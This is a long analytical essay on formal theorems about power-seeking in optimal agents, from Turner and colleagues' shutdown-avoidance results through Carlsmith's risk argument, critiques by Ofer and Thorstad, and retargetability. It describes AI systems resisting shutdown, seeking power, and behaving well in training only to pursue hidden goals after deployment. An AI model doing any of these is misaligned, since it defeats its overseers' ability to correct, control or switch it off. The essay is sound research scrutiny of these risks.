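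Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach both this state and another such state with certainty, then for most distributions the optimal long-run outcome is at least as likely to lie elsewhere as in the first state. With only two such states, the two outcomes could be equally likely. If the agent can also reach a third with certainty, it is false that for most distributions the optimal outcome is at least as likely to lie in the first state as elsewhere.

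The corollary concerns where the agent stays, and a robot may well pass through the middle of a room without stopping. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so one that would do better by ending up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that if shutdown is a terminal state and the corollary's conditions hold, average-reward agents tend to avoid it. The earlier conclusion about the full game of Pac-Man also follows, as long as the final screen shows the state of the board, so that different deaths count as different states. Turner told AXRP that if every game ended on the same blank screen, these agents would not necessarily prefer to survive.

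The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Russell's coffee robot doesn't meet the corollary's conditions, since neither of its actions is certain to lead to *off*. Yet in the one orbit counted above, pressing the button was optimal for more reward functions than the other action was. When an environment doesn't meet the conditions, agents may still tend to avoid shutdown, but whether they do has to be worked out another way.

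Theorem 6.13 also doesn't establish which route the agent will take. As in the earlier counterexample, a state with more POWER can be a detour. Turner said on AXRP that some alignment researchers had taken the general claim to be true, so they became suspicious of his model when it produced exceptions like this.

The exceptions disappear when the agent must choose permanently between two sets of long-run outcomes with no overlap. If the first set contains a copy of the second, the action leading to the first tends to be optimal (Theorem 6.13) and, when γ = 1, also tends to lead to more POWER (Proposition 6.12). Turner and colleagues thought such choices were reasonably common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

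For POWER, treating an agent with γ = 0.999 as if it maximized average reward is partly justified. The paper proves that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. For optimal actions, Turner and colleagues left the connection to future work. The corridor example shows that the "most" claim can't be extended unchanged to γ just below 1, because however close γ is to 1, dying is still optimal for more of the rearranged reward functions than surviving is. But this only happens because several endings have the same reward. If they all have different rewards, then for γ close enough to 1 the best ending outweighs anything that happens on the way, and the count is the same as for average reward.

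### What the authors proved and what they conjectured

The paper's closing discussion goes further than the theorems. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who plan to deactivate a real-world agent if it misbehaves, and write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This applies the shutdown result, and it depends on the real situation having the structure that the corollary requires. They also conjecture that if an agent discounts the future very little, its best policy will usually be to gain power by gathering resources, at the expense of other agents.

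Turner and colleagues did not prove the conjecture. Their theorems contain no resources, only states and the ways to move between them. Other agents appear only as part of the environment's fixed behavior. They say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, by contrast, proved theorems about resources but none about self-preservation.

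Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their models differ from real AI systems. The agents in the models always know exactly which state they are in, while most real tasks are only partially observable. A robot in a house, for example, can't see through the walls. The agents also follow optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues note that in a complicated environment even a learned policy with superhuman performance is rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to generalize, because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. They left partial observability and suboptimal policies for future work.

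They also asked for results about environments that are "almost similar". If chance affects two parts of an environment in slightly different ways, there may be no exact copy of one in the other. Turner told AXRP that the theorems shouldn't become useless because somebody changes one transition probability by 0.0001. He suspected that a slightly weaker conclusion would survive, but had not proved it at the time.

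"Most" here means at least half of the rearranged reward functions. In the Pac-Man example, four of the six favor survival, and a second swap (death with the apple) is available. The 2021 paper also left open whether having many such swaps guarantees a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved that it does under certain conditions.

Perhaps the most important caveat is that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues argue that, without any other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking when their conditions hold. But the designers' aims are further information. If the designers of the Pac-Man agent wanted it to die, they could choose one of the two arrangements that favor death, even though these are in the minority. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that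 don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true of real tasks, but it is a claim about how well people can specify what they want, which counting rearrangements can't establish.

The paper's conclusion says that the results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change estimates of the risk from real-world AI, because it deals with optimal policies and full observability.

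## How the case for AI risk used the theorems, 2020–2022

Turner was cautious about what his results meant for real AI, but people writing about AI's dangers had begun to cite them before the 2021 version came out. One was Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that people who disagreed with the conclusion could say which premise they rejected.

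### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. It pursues objectives by making plans with a model of the world, and the model is accurate enough to predict what would happen if the system got more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, plans its moves but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board.

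Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
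| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned readers not to rely on the exact figures, since his low-end guesses for the premises gave about 1 per cent and his high-end guesses gave about 40 per cent.

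Instrumental convergence supports premise 3. Carlsmith needs it because many faults in a system's objectives would do only limited harm. His example is an AI system running an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but during certain storms it supplies only town A. People in town B might suffer badly, but humanity's future is not at stake. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith uses his version of instrumental convergence to connect the fault to this behavior. He argues that if an APS system makes plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, one should expect by default that in some circumstances it would also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

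"Some circumstances" here includes any that are physically possible, even if the system will never meet them. Premise 3 is about the circumstances the system will actually face, so instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish the premise. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a useful APS system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that behaves well in practice, because designers can also limit what a system can do and control where people use it. This uncertainty is a large part of why he chose 40 per cent.

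Carlsmith gave no separate probability for instrumental convergence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises, lists as a separate claim that some capable systems with faulty goals will seek power to achieve them. In Carlsmith's version, anyone who doubts this claim has to lower the probability of premise 3, which lowers the total in proportion. If premise 3 were 10 per cent likely, the total would be just over 1 per cent, and if it were 80 per cent likely, the total would be about 10 per cent.

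### Turner's results in Carlsmith's report and talk

Carlsmith refers readers to Turner in footnotes. In one, he defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, and recommends Turner and colleagues for a more formal definition. His defense of instrumental convergence is informal. He argues that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives ("it is so almost by definition"), so an agent that pursues a faulty objective and understands its situation will generally have a reason to gain power and keep it. In a footnote to this defense, he refers readers to Turner for "a formal version of a similar argument".

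The footnotes give the dates 2019 and 2020, when Turner's theorems still assumed independent, identically distributed (IID) rewards. He did not expect realistic tasks to have such rewards, so the formal argument applied to far fewer cases than the informal one it accompanied.

Carlsmith's argument was also about a different kind of agent. Turner's agents maximize a reward function exactly, but Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on "utility function maximization". He required only that an APS system's planning be enough like a person's planning of a trip from New York to San Francisco for similar predictions to work. He didn't assume that the system's objectives are simple, long-term or constant, or that it helps to think of the system as maximizing anything.

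In March 2022 Carlsmith presented the argument in a lecture series hosted by Harvard Effective Altruism, and he later posted the lecture as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. In the main talk he stated instrumental convergence briefly, said there was a lot one could question about it, and moved on. Turner came up when someone in the audience asked why anyone should believe it.

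Carlsmith gave three reasons to think that power is useful for many objectives. First, one can go through particular forms of power, such as energy, technology and survival, and ask which objectives they would serve. Second, people want money for all sorts of purposes. Third, he cited Turner's formal results, which he described as showing that, for a large class of objectives, systems have a strong reason to "get to the states that give them many more options".

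Carlsmith's answer is a fair account of the idea behind the theorems about where an agent ends up. As a general statement it is too strong, because it leaves out the theorems' conditions and because reaching a position with more options can take an agent out of its way. He was responding to an audience question and may not have wanted to go into this. One commenter on the transcript objected that very few people could tell which environments the theorems cover.

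### A formal statement of Bostrom's thesis

Carlsmith thought the existing analysis of AI risk most similar to his own was probably *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He cited Ngo for another way a system could become power-seeking. If gaining power was correlated with good performance in training, the system might come to want power for its own sake. That possibility doesn't depend on what most goals have in common, so Turner's theorems have no bearing on it.

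Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the system seeks resources for their own sake. They wanted to restate the older arguments in terms of current training methods, in which a neural network learns first from large amounts of data and then from human ratings of its behavior.

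Ngo and colleagues' argument about power has three parts: many goals give an agent reason to seek power, training would reinforce goals that have this effect, and advanced systems with such goals could gain control of key levers of power. They use Turner's work in the first part. They start with Bostrom's thesis, which they call the core intuition, and Russell's coffee robot, and then list a few other means that would help with many goals. After this, they say that Turner and colleagues provided "a formal statement" of Bostrom's thesis. Unlike Carlsmith's report, the paper discusses the theorem in the main text, but as support for a claim it has already argued for in words. Later revisions also cite extensions of the theorems and experiments on language models.

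According to Ngo and colleagues' summary of the result, if a reward function is picked at random, the best policy for it will usually head for "high-power states" in a wide class of environments. This summary resembles the general theorem that Turner hoped for in 2019, which turned out to be false. It also describes the 2021 paper in terms of random rewards, although that paper's main advance was to replace random draws with a count of rearrangements.

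The theorem also leaves open how far into the future a system's goals reach, which matters a great deal to Ngo and colleagues' argument. They concede that the coffee robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, as LeCun had pointed out in 2019. They therefore concentrate on goals that apply over long periods, on a large scale or in unprecedented situations. In Turner's models, the modeller chooses the discount rate, which sets how much the future matters, but Ngo and colleagues have to argue that training would produce far-reaching goals. One of their reasons is that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French, perhaps because "follow instructions" is a simpler rule than "follow instructions in English".

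The second part of their argument applies instrumental convergence to training itself. It concerns a system that already has some far-reaching goal and knows it is in training. If the system scores well, people are more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it. Scoring well also makes further training less likely to change its goal, because training reinforces whatever led to the high score. A system could behave well in training for the sake of almost any long-term goal, then pursue that goal more openly after release. Ngo and colleagues base this argument on the structure of the training process and on comparisons with people, such as employees who work harder when their manager is in the room, rather than on Turner's theorems.

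### Incentives without a timetable

Carlsmith did not assume an intelligence explosion. He distinguished five possibilities that discussions of AI risk often combine: very fast progress, progress faster than past trends would suggest, one group getting far ahead of everyone else, an intelligence explosion, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He agreed that these possibilities matter, but thought that serious risks could arise without any of them. In his talk he gave the example of humans, who as a whole now dominate chimpanzees although no single human took over.

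Without an intelligence explosion, people would have more time to respond. Carlsmith expected early failures in weaker systems. For example, a program might try to open a Bitcoin wallet, and its developers would notice and shut it down. He thought such warnings would help but might not be enough, because people can know about a problem for years without solving it, as with climate change. He also worried that developers might fix the behavior they can see without correcting the objective behind it. If they penalize a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Still, the chance to respond was one reason he put premise 5 at 40 per cent.

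Turner's theorems suited this version of the argument because they concern incentives. In a Markov decision process, the agent's abilities stay fixed and the time steps have no set length, so the proofs don't depend on whether the agent acquired those abilities in a week or over decades. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes "no claims about when" large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. People who expect gradual progress can therefore cite the theorems as readily as those who expect a sudden jump. The theorems also seem to give people who expect gradual progress a reason to think separately built systems will go wrong in the same direction.

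However, the models don't closely describe a world of many competing systems, because they contain no rivals who change their plans in response to the agent. Using a more abstract decision-theoretic framework, Tarsney found that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The leading system might have such a chance after an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's argument has to work for a world of many comparable systems, where any one system usually wouldn't have it.

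Ngo and colleagues cited Turner but did not set the intelligence explosion aside. They wrote that once AI systems can automate building better AI systems, progress will probably speed up significantly, which could rapidly produce superhuman systems that seek power on a large scale. In 2026 leading researchers again argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, so the case for AI risk now includes both the argument from runaway progress and the argument from power-seeking.

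### The argument without the theorems

Carlsmith could have left Turner out of his report and changed almost nothing else. The argument is also older than the theorems. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, described the report's subject as "the classic AI risk argument" in his summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2021).

To see what the theorems could contribute, it helps to look at the prediction that Carlsmith wants to make. He says that one should expect a system to seek power in a given situation if three conditions hold:

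- the system would be planning in pursuit of a faulty objective there;
- seeking power would promote that objective;
- the system's model of the world enables it to recognize this.

Turner's theorems address only whether seeking power would help an agent achieve its objective. They assume the agent finds the best plan, so they can't show that a real system plans well enough or recognizes how power could help it.

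Carlsmith's other evidence that power is useful is informal. Part of it rests on defining power as whatever helps with many objectives, which makes power useful by definition. But this doesn't settle whether a particular thing, such as money or staying switched on, would help a particular system, and Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim.

Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and then to lock away the ramps the seekers could use to get in. Carlsmith notes that it's unclear how much planning this involved, and that the researchers seem to have designed the game to find out whether the agents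 would learn to use tools.

Most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, which critics have taken as evidence against instrumental convergence. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because for most of them the effort would be a bad bet, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. He answers Zador and LeCun's point about evolution much as Russell did, but he takes one version of it more seriously, namely that evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that don't seek power, whereas AI developers can train against power-seeking.

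The theorems give Carlsmith an answer to anyone who suspects that he chose convenient examples. Russell's coffee robot, the hide-and-seek agents and the billion-dollar check are all cases that somebody selected. When a model meets a theorem's conditions, the theorem covers every way of rearranging the rewards in that model, including goals that nobody would think to mention. The theorems also make it possible to say more precisely when the power-seeking pattern fails, though Carlsmith's argument did not use this.

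Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise 3 would probably not change much. His explanation of the figure covers how well designers can control what a system wants, whether tests would reveal problems, and whether people would deploy a risky system anyway, but it doesn't mention Turner. He is hopeful mainly because training may strongly discourage any power-seeking that developers can observe. The electricity system, for example, might go on favoring town A without considering plans to break into other computers. Carlsmith doubts this would be easy to arrange, since the system would have to keep overlooking something it could work out from its own model of the world. But premise 3 concerns systems that have been trained and look good enough to deploy, and a theorem that gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight can't show what those systems will want.

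Carlsmith also sketched a version of the argument that doesn't mention goals or planning. Suppose a system has brought about a certain kind of result in many complicated situations, and gaining power would help it do so in a new one. If its behavior carries over, we should expect it to gain power there. Carlsmith thought this argument would be weaker if training had rewarded the system for getting results without any visible power-seeking. The argument depends on how behavior generalizes from training, which Turner's theorems don't address.

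The general idea that power is useful for many goals doesn't depend on Turner's theorems either. Tarsney, working in his own framework, concludes that the idea contains "at least an element of truth". But he warns that it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for AI risk needs a much stronger claim, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

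## Which environments the theorems cover, and how the description of states changes the count

Ofer, the commenter who complained under Carlsmith's transcript that very few people could tell which environments Turner's theorems cover, had been arguing with Turner about this in forum comments since 2021. Ofer didn't deny that the theorems prove something useful, but thought that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to find out what it was, and that informal summaries made the results look more impressive than they are. When someone asked for details, Ofer said that the theorems generally don't apply to environments that involve chance, may not apply if the agent can go around in a loop, and don't apply in states where the agent can take an action and then undo it. These would be serious restrictions, because a robot that works in a house deals with all three constantly.

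### Chance, loops and reversible actions

Turner and colleagues allow actions to have random results, so chance alone doesn't rule the theorems out. But one set of options has to contain an exact copy of another, including the probabilities. Ofer's example was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random and the final screen shows where the ghosts are. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost now, the game is certain to end on one particular screen, but if he survives, no strategy can guarantee any particular final screen. Relabeling states can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the paper's result about avoiding terminal states doesn't apply to this version of the game.

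A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the claim about "most" reward functions can fail. Pac-Man can die, or he can go for a cherry or an apple, but one time in ten he slips and gets the other fruit. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, survival is still best in four of the six ways to assign them to the three outcomes. With utilities of 10, 9.5 and 0, Pac-Man does better by dying even when death is worth 9.5, because aiming for the fruit worth 10 earns him only 9 on average. Death is also best when it is worth 10, so it is best in four of the six arrangements. This one orbit is enough to make the claim false.

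Turner replied, as he did on AXRP, that a near match should be nearly good enough. This time he also sketched a reason, which is that a small change in the probabilities should only slightly change how often an action is optimal. The Pac-Man example supports this. Suppose the three utilities are independent draws from the numbers between 0 and 1. Death is then best for a third of reward functions if Pac-Man never slips, and for about 37 per cent if he slips one time in ten. But if he slips half the time, he has no control over which fruit he gets, and death is best for half of them. Turner's reply is therefore convincing when chance leaves the agent most of its control.

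Ofer also asked for an environment with chance at every step to which the theorems do apply, and one is easy to make up. Suppose a robot's off switch is equally likely to lead to either of two shutdown screens. Each of two doors is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms, and the robot stays in whichever room it enters. Swapping the shutdown screens with the rooms behind the first door turns the switch's outcomes into an exact copy of that door's, and the second door is an additional option. But if the switch were slightly more likely to produce one screen than the other, the copy would no longer be exact. Ofer was right that few realistic environments with chance will meet the conditions.

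Loops are less of a problem. The maze in the 2021 paper has a loop on each side and still meets the conditions. Ofer claimed only that loops may cause trouble, and they do when one side has a kind of loop that the other lacks. For example, a robot might be able either to switch itself off or to patrol two rooms forever, without being able to stop in either. In the long run, patrolling earns the average of the two rooms' rewards. If one of the three states (the two rooms and off) has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, patrolling is better in two of the three arrangements. If two states have a reward of 1 and the third has 0, shutdown is better in two of the three. Neither option is better for a majority of the reward functions in every orbit, so neither is better for "most" reward functions.

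Ofer's claim about reversible actions is too strong. Suppose a robot in a hallway can either switch itself off for good or enter a room, where it can stay or come back out. Entering the room is reversible, but the conditions of Proposition 6.9 still hold, because swapping *off* with *room* turns the plan of shutting down into the plan of staying in the room, and the robot has no other way out of the hallway. Entering the room is therefore at least as likely as shutdown to be optimal for most distributions over reward functions. Reversibility becomes a problem if the hallway has a third exit, such as one to a warehouse. The robot could then go to the warehouse directly or visit the room first, which violates the proposition's condition for comparing how often actions are optimal.

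An agent also gains little power from a step it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states with certainty in a single step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The choices that matter for power are mostly irreversible, as shutdown usually is.

Ofer's better example was a car on a one-way street, which resembles the paper's case of POWER as a detour. The street has five places where the car can stop for good, and the last stands for shutdown. The car seeks POWER by staying at the first place, but if each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, it should drive on in four cases out of five. Turner answered that most reward functions still favor stopping somewhere before the last place, as his theorems predict. He explained that staying and driving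 on don't meet the conditions for comparing two actions, because the car can still reach all the later places if it waits.

Turner agreed that the paper should have explained more clearly that the two sets of outcomes must not overlap. He didn't agree that he still had to show why the environments that meet his conditions are worth studying. He compared the demand to asking someone why they bought a hammer they already use regularly. Ofer still wanted a simple description of the environments covered, which is reasonable to ask of a paper whose abstract refers to "many environments".

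### Splitting one state into many

Even when an environment meets all the conditions, the result depends on how many states it has. Suppose an agent that maximizes average reward can end up in any of four states, shutdown and three rooms, all with different rewards. Shutdown is best in a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. Now suppose the model has nine shutdown states instead of one, each with a different message on the screen, and the agent can choose among them. Nine of the twelve possible final states are now versions of shutdown, so some version of shutdown is best in three quarters of the assignments. The rooms are the same in both models, and the agent is just as inactive after shutdown.

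Ofer raised this problem with the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog's contents in the state, two situations that differ only in how the student got there become different states. The student then has the same number of possible futures after every action, and all states have the same POWER if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

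Turner's own analysis of different kinds of goals gives a similar result. Suppose an agent first chooses between dying and surviving, and then presses one of two buttons at each of three further steps. If it is alive, each button produces a different screen. If it is dead, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays the same. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is Turner's.)

| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Survival is best in |
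|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses and screens | 8 | 8 | 1/2 of arrangements |
| All the screens, but not the presses | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Only the final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

If the agent's goals are about its own button presses, it has as many things to want after death as before, and the tendency to survive disappears. Turner accepted this but thought it had little bearing on practical goals, since people don't usually want a machine to press buttons in a certain order for its own sake. He also thought Ofer's log of actions was unrealistic, because it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent had been blown up, which an ordinary security camera would not do. Ofer answered by imagining a robot shut in a box, where it can't affect anything outside but something still detects its choices. Ofer added that in a deterministic world whose history can be worked out from its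 present state, the world itself is usually a complete log.

Turner's main reply, in the forum post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (also on his website as *MDPs are not subjective*), was that modelers aren't free to split states as they like. He had once believed that the theorems depended on subjective modeling choices. An agent receives observations in a particular form, such as camera images or game screens, and sends out actions in a particular form, such as numbers from 1 to 10. If what it sees next depends only on its current observation and latest action, these two encodings and the workings of the environment determine the whole model. The claim that the game-over screen in Pac-Man is really "5 googolplex" different states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner conceded that if it were true, optimal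 agents would tend to die immediately, because dying would give them so many choices.

This is a good answer to anyone who invents states to get a different result. We may not know how a future system will encode its observations, but it will encode them in some definite way. The answer also raises a problem for the theorems. If the encoding determines the count, changing the encoding can change the count even when it makes no difference to anything people care about. Programmers could let a player who has lost choose among a thousand background colors for the game-over screen. These would be a thousand real states by Turner's standard, and dying would be best in many more arrangements than before.

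### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on a change of this kind. He starts from the maze in the 2021 paper, where the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move between any two dream states in one step but can never leave. Each dream state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on either side of the maze. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and at least as likely as going right.

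Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two possible responses, both bad. They can accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their systems about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but he argues that if a thousand similar dream states count for no more than one shutdown state, we can't learn much about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents it as a single state.

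Turner's point about encodings doesn't answer Thorstad, who changes the environment itself and not just its description. A defender could still accept that most rearranged reward functions favor Dreamland and deny that building one would make anybody safer, as Russell's coffee robot shows. In the version worked out earlier, pressing the button that disables the human was better for three of the five rearrangements of the robot's reward function, and walking past the human was better for one. Suppose that being switched off now sends the robot to a Dreamland with nine states. The orbit grows to thirteen members. Walking is better for nine of them, because only a robot that risks being switched off can reach Dreamland, and pressing is still better for three. But the robot people actually built is rewarded for coffee, and Dreamland has none, so at γ = 0.99 it still presses the button.

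So Dreamland wouldn't be the easy fix that Thorstad describes unless developers also gave the robot a reason to want something there. The drawback of this defense is that the vote went from three to one in favor of pressing to nine to three against it, while the robot's behavior stayed the same. Someone who relied on the vote to predict that behavior would have been right before the change and wrong after it.

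### Counting features

The other response, that an agent would treat similar states alike, is stronger than Thorstad allows. Turner had already worked out a way to keep counting without treating every state as a separate thing to want. He pointed out that nobody can choose an independent reward for each of a trillion states. Designers reward what they can observe, such as points in a game or a solved Rubik's cube. Such a goal depends on features of a state, and in the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum:

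R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Each f is a number that describes the state, such as 1 if it contains a star and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that feature's weight in the goal. One then rearranges the weights among the features without rearranging the individual states.

In Turner's first example, an agent can go left, where there are two terminal states, or right, where there are three. If all the rewards are different, three fifths of the ways to arrange them among the five states favor going right, although his theorems guaranteed only half. If the agent instead cares only about the shape it is standing on, there are three shapes to count. The left side has only triangles, and the right side has a circle and a star. Turner concluded that at least two thirds of the ways to rearrange the weights on these shapes favor going right, so in this case counting features makes the result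 stronger.

Features can also undo the effect of splitting a state. In the example with nine versions of shutdown and three rooms, if all nine shutdown screens show a triangle and the rooms contain a circle, a square and a star, there are four weights to rearrange. The triangle has the highest weight in a quarter of the arrangements, and adding more screens makes no difference as long as they all show triangles. Similarly, if every dream state in Dreamland has the same features, the agent's goal doesn't distinguish between them, and the agent still prefers to stay awake under most arrangements of the weights.

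Whether this works depends on the features. Turner noted that if the only features are "alive" and "dead", each is best in half the arrangements, even if counting individual states would have favored survival by a thousand to one. Ofer had made a similar point about the paper's example of a robot in a room with a vase. Switching *broken* and *intact* turns every goal that favors keeping the vase into one that favors breaking it, so neither kind of goal has a majority. Turner replied that his claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, since a robot that waits can still break it later.

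Sometimes the result fails completely. In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's coordinates on a grid. The agent starts at (0, 0) and can go left to a terminal state at (−1, −1) or right to one at (1, 1). If the weights on the two coordinates are −1 and −2, the left terminal state is worth 3 and the right one −3. Swapping the weights doesn't change these values, so the agent goes left in either case. With weights of 1 and 2, it goes right in either order. There is no tendency in either direction across all orbits, although the two sides of the grid are mirror images of each other.

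The result can still hold when states are described by coordinates. If going up leads only to (0, 1) and going right gives access to (1, 0) and other squares, swapping the two weights turns any goal that favors going up into one that favors going right. Turner found that a result about states carries over to features if swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same answer as reading off the features and then swapping those. The grid with negative coordinates fails this condition because exchanging left and right changes the signs of the coordinates, which no exchange of *x* and *y* can do.

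Turner also stated a more general condition for any restricted set of goals that people might plausibly give an agent. Whenever a plausible goal favors the smaller set of outcomes, the goal produced by the swap must be plausible too. Otherwise, the goals favoring the smaller set can't be paired off with plausible goals favoring the larger one. He judged that the ways people specify goals were flexible enough to meet this condition where it mattered.

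His example of the strategy game StarCraft II shows how much depends on this judgment. Suppose a system's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If any weight is positive, a system that learns well enough will gather as much of that resource as it can and try to stay in the game to do so. If all the weights are negative, it will throw its resources away, and rearranging the weights won't change that, since they all stay negative. We can expect the system to gather resources because we know that hardly anyone who wanted to win at StarCraft would make every weight negative, and counting the arrangements adds very little to that reason.

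## Removing the assumption of optimal behaviour, 2022

Every theorem so far concerns the best plan available to an agent, which trained systems rarely find. Suppose Pac-Man's cherry is worth 10 and death is worth 9.9. Surviving is optimal, but an agent that dies at once still gets 99 per cent of the available reward. Most people would call that agent nearly optimal, but theorems about optimal policies don't apply to it. A real system may fall much further short, because it learned from limited experience and may never have come across the best plan. Turner and his 2021 co-authors expected their conclusions to carry over to such systems, but they had not proved it.

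At NeurIPS in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli answered that the argument had never needed optimality. In the Pac-Man example with three endings, it requires only that swapping the utilities of death and a fruit turns an agent that chooses death into one that chooses to survive. Many agents behave this way without maximizing utility or anything else. Turner and Tadepalli call decision procedures with this property retargetable.

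### Counting settings instead of optimal plans

A decision procedure here is anything that takes a setting, written θ, and gives a probability for each set of outcomes. The setting may be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or just a number on a dial. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set A. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement φ reverses every choice in favor of A:

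if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ), for every setting θ

Here φ·θ is the setting after the rearrangement. The 2021 pairing argument, without the assumption of optimality, then shows that at least as many members of every orbit favor B as favor A.

The stronger version uses several rearrangements. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, one can find n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

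- each of them turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B;
- the new settings are ones that the procedure accepts;
- two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that, under these conditions, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favor B as settings that favor A. The proof starts with the k settings in an orbit that favor A. The first rearrangement turns them into k settings that favor B, which are all different because a rearrangement is reversible. The second rearrangement gives another k, and the third condition guarantees that none of these is among the first k. Together, the n rearrangements give n × k different settings that favor B.

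The third condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli give an example with six settings, three favoring death and three favoring survival. Swapping death with either the cherry or the apple turns every setting that favors death into one that favors survival. But both swaps produce the same three settings, so survival has no majority.

The theorem answers the 2021 paper's open question about larger majorities. In that paper's maze, shutdown is one of four places where the agent can stay for good. The old theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least half of every orbit, and the new one raises this to three quarters. For the full game of Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli guess that immediate death may be optimal for only one reward function in a million. The theorem guarantees only whole-number ratios, so if one side has two outcomes and the other has three,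 it guarantees only one to one. The natural ratio of three to two is still a conjecture.

### The opening move in Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. At the start the agent has five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only *down* and B contain the other four.

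Suppose an agent gives each move a reward and picks the move with the highest. If that move is *down*, swapping its reward with that of *jump*, *up*, *left* or *right* makes the agent pick that move instead. The procedure is therefore four-fold retargetable, and at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards favor the other four moves as favor *down*. Five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways. *Down* has the highest reward in 24 of them and another move does in 96, so the ratio is exactly four to one. The ratio can be higher when rewards tie. If two moves share the top reward and the agent breaks ties at random, no arrangement makes *down* more likely than the other four moves together.

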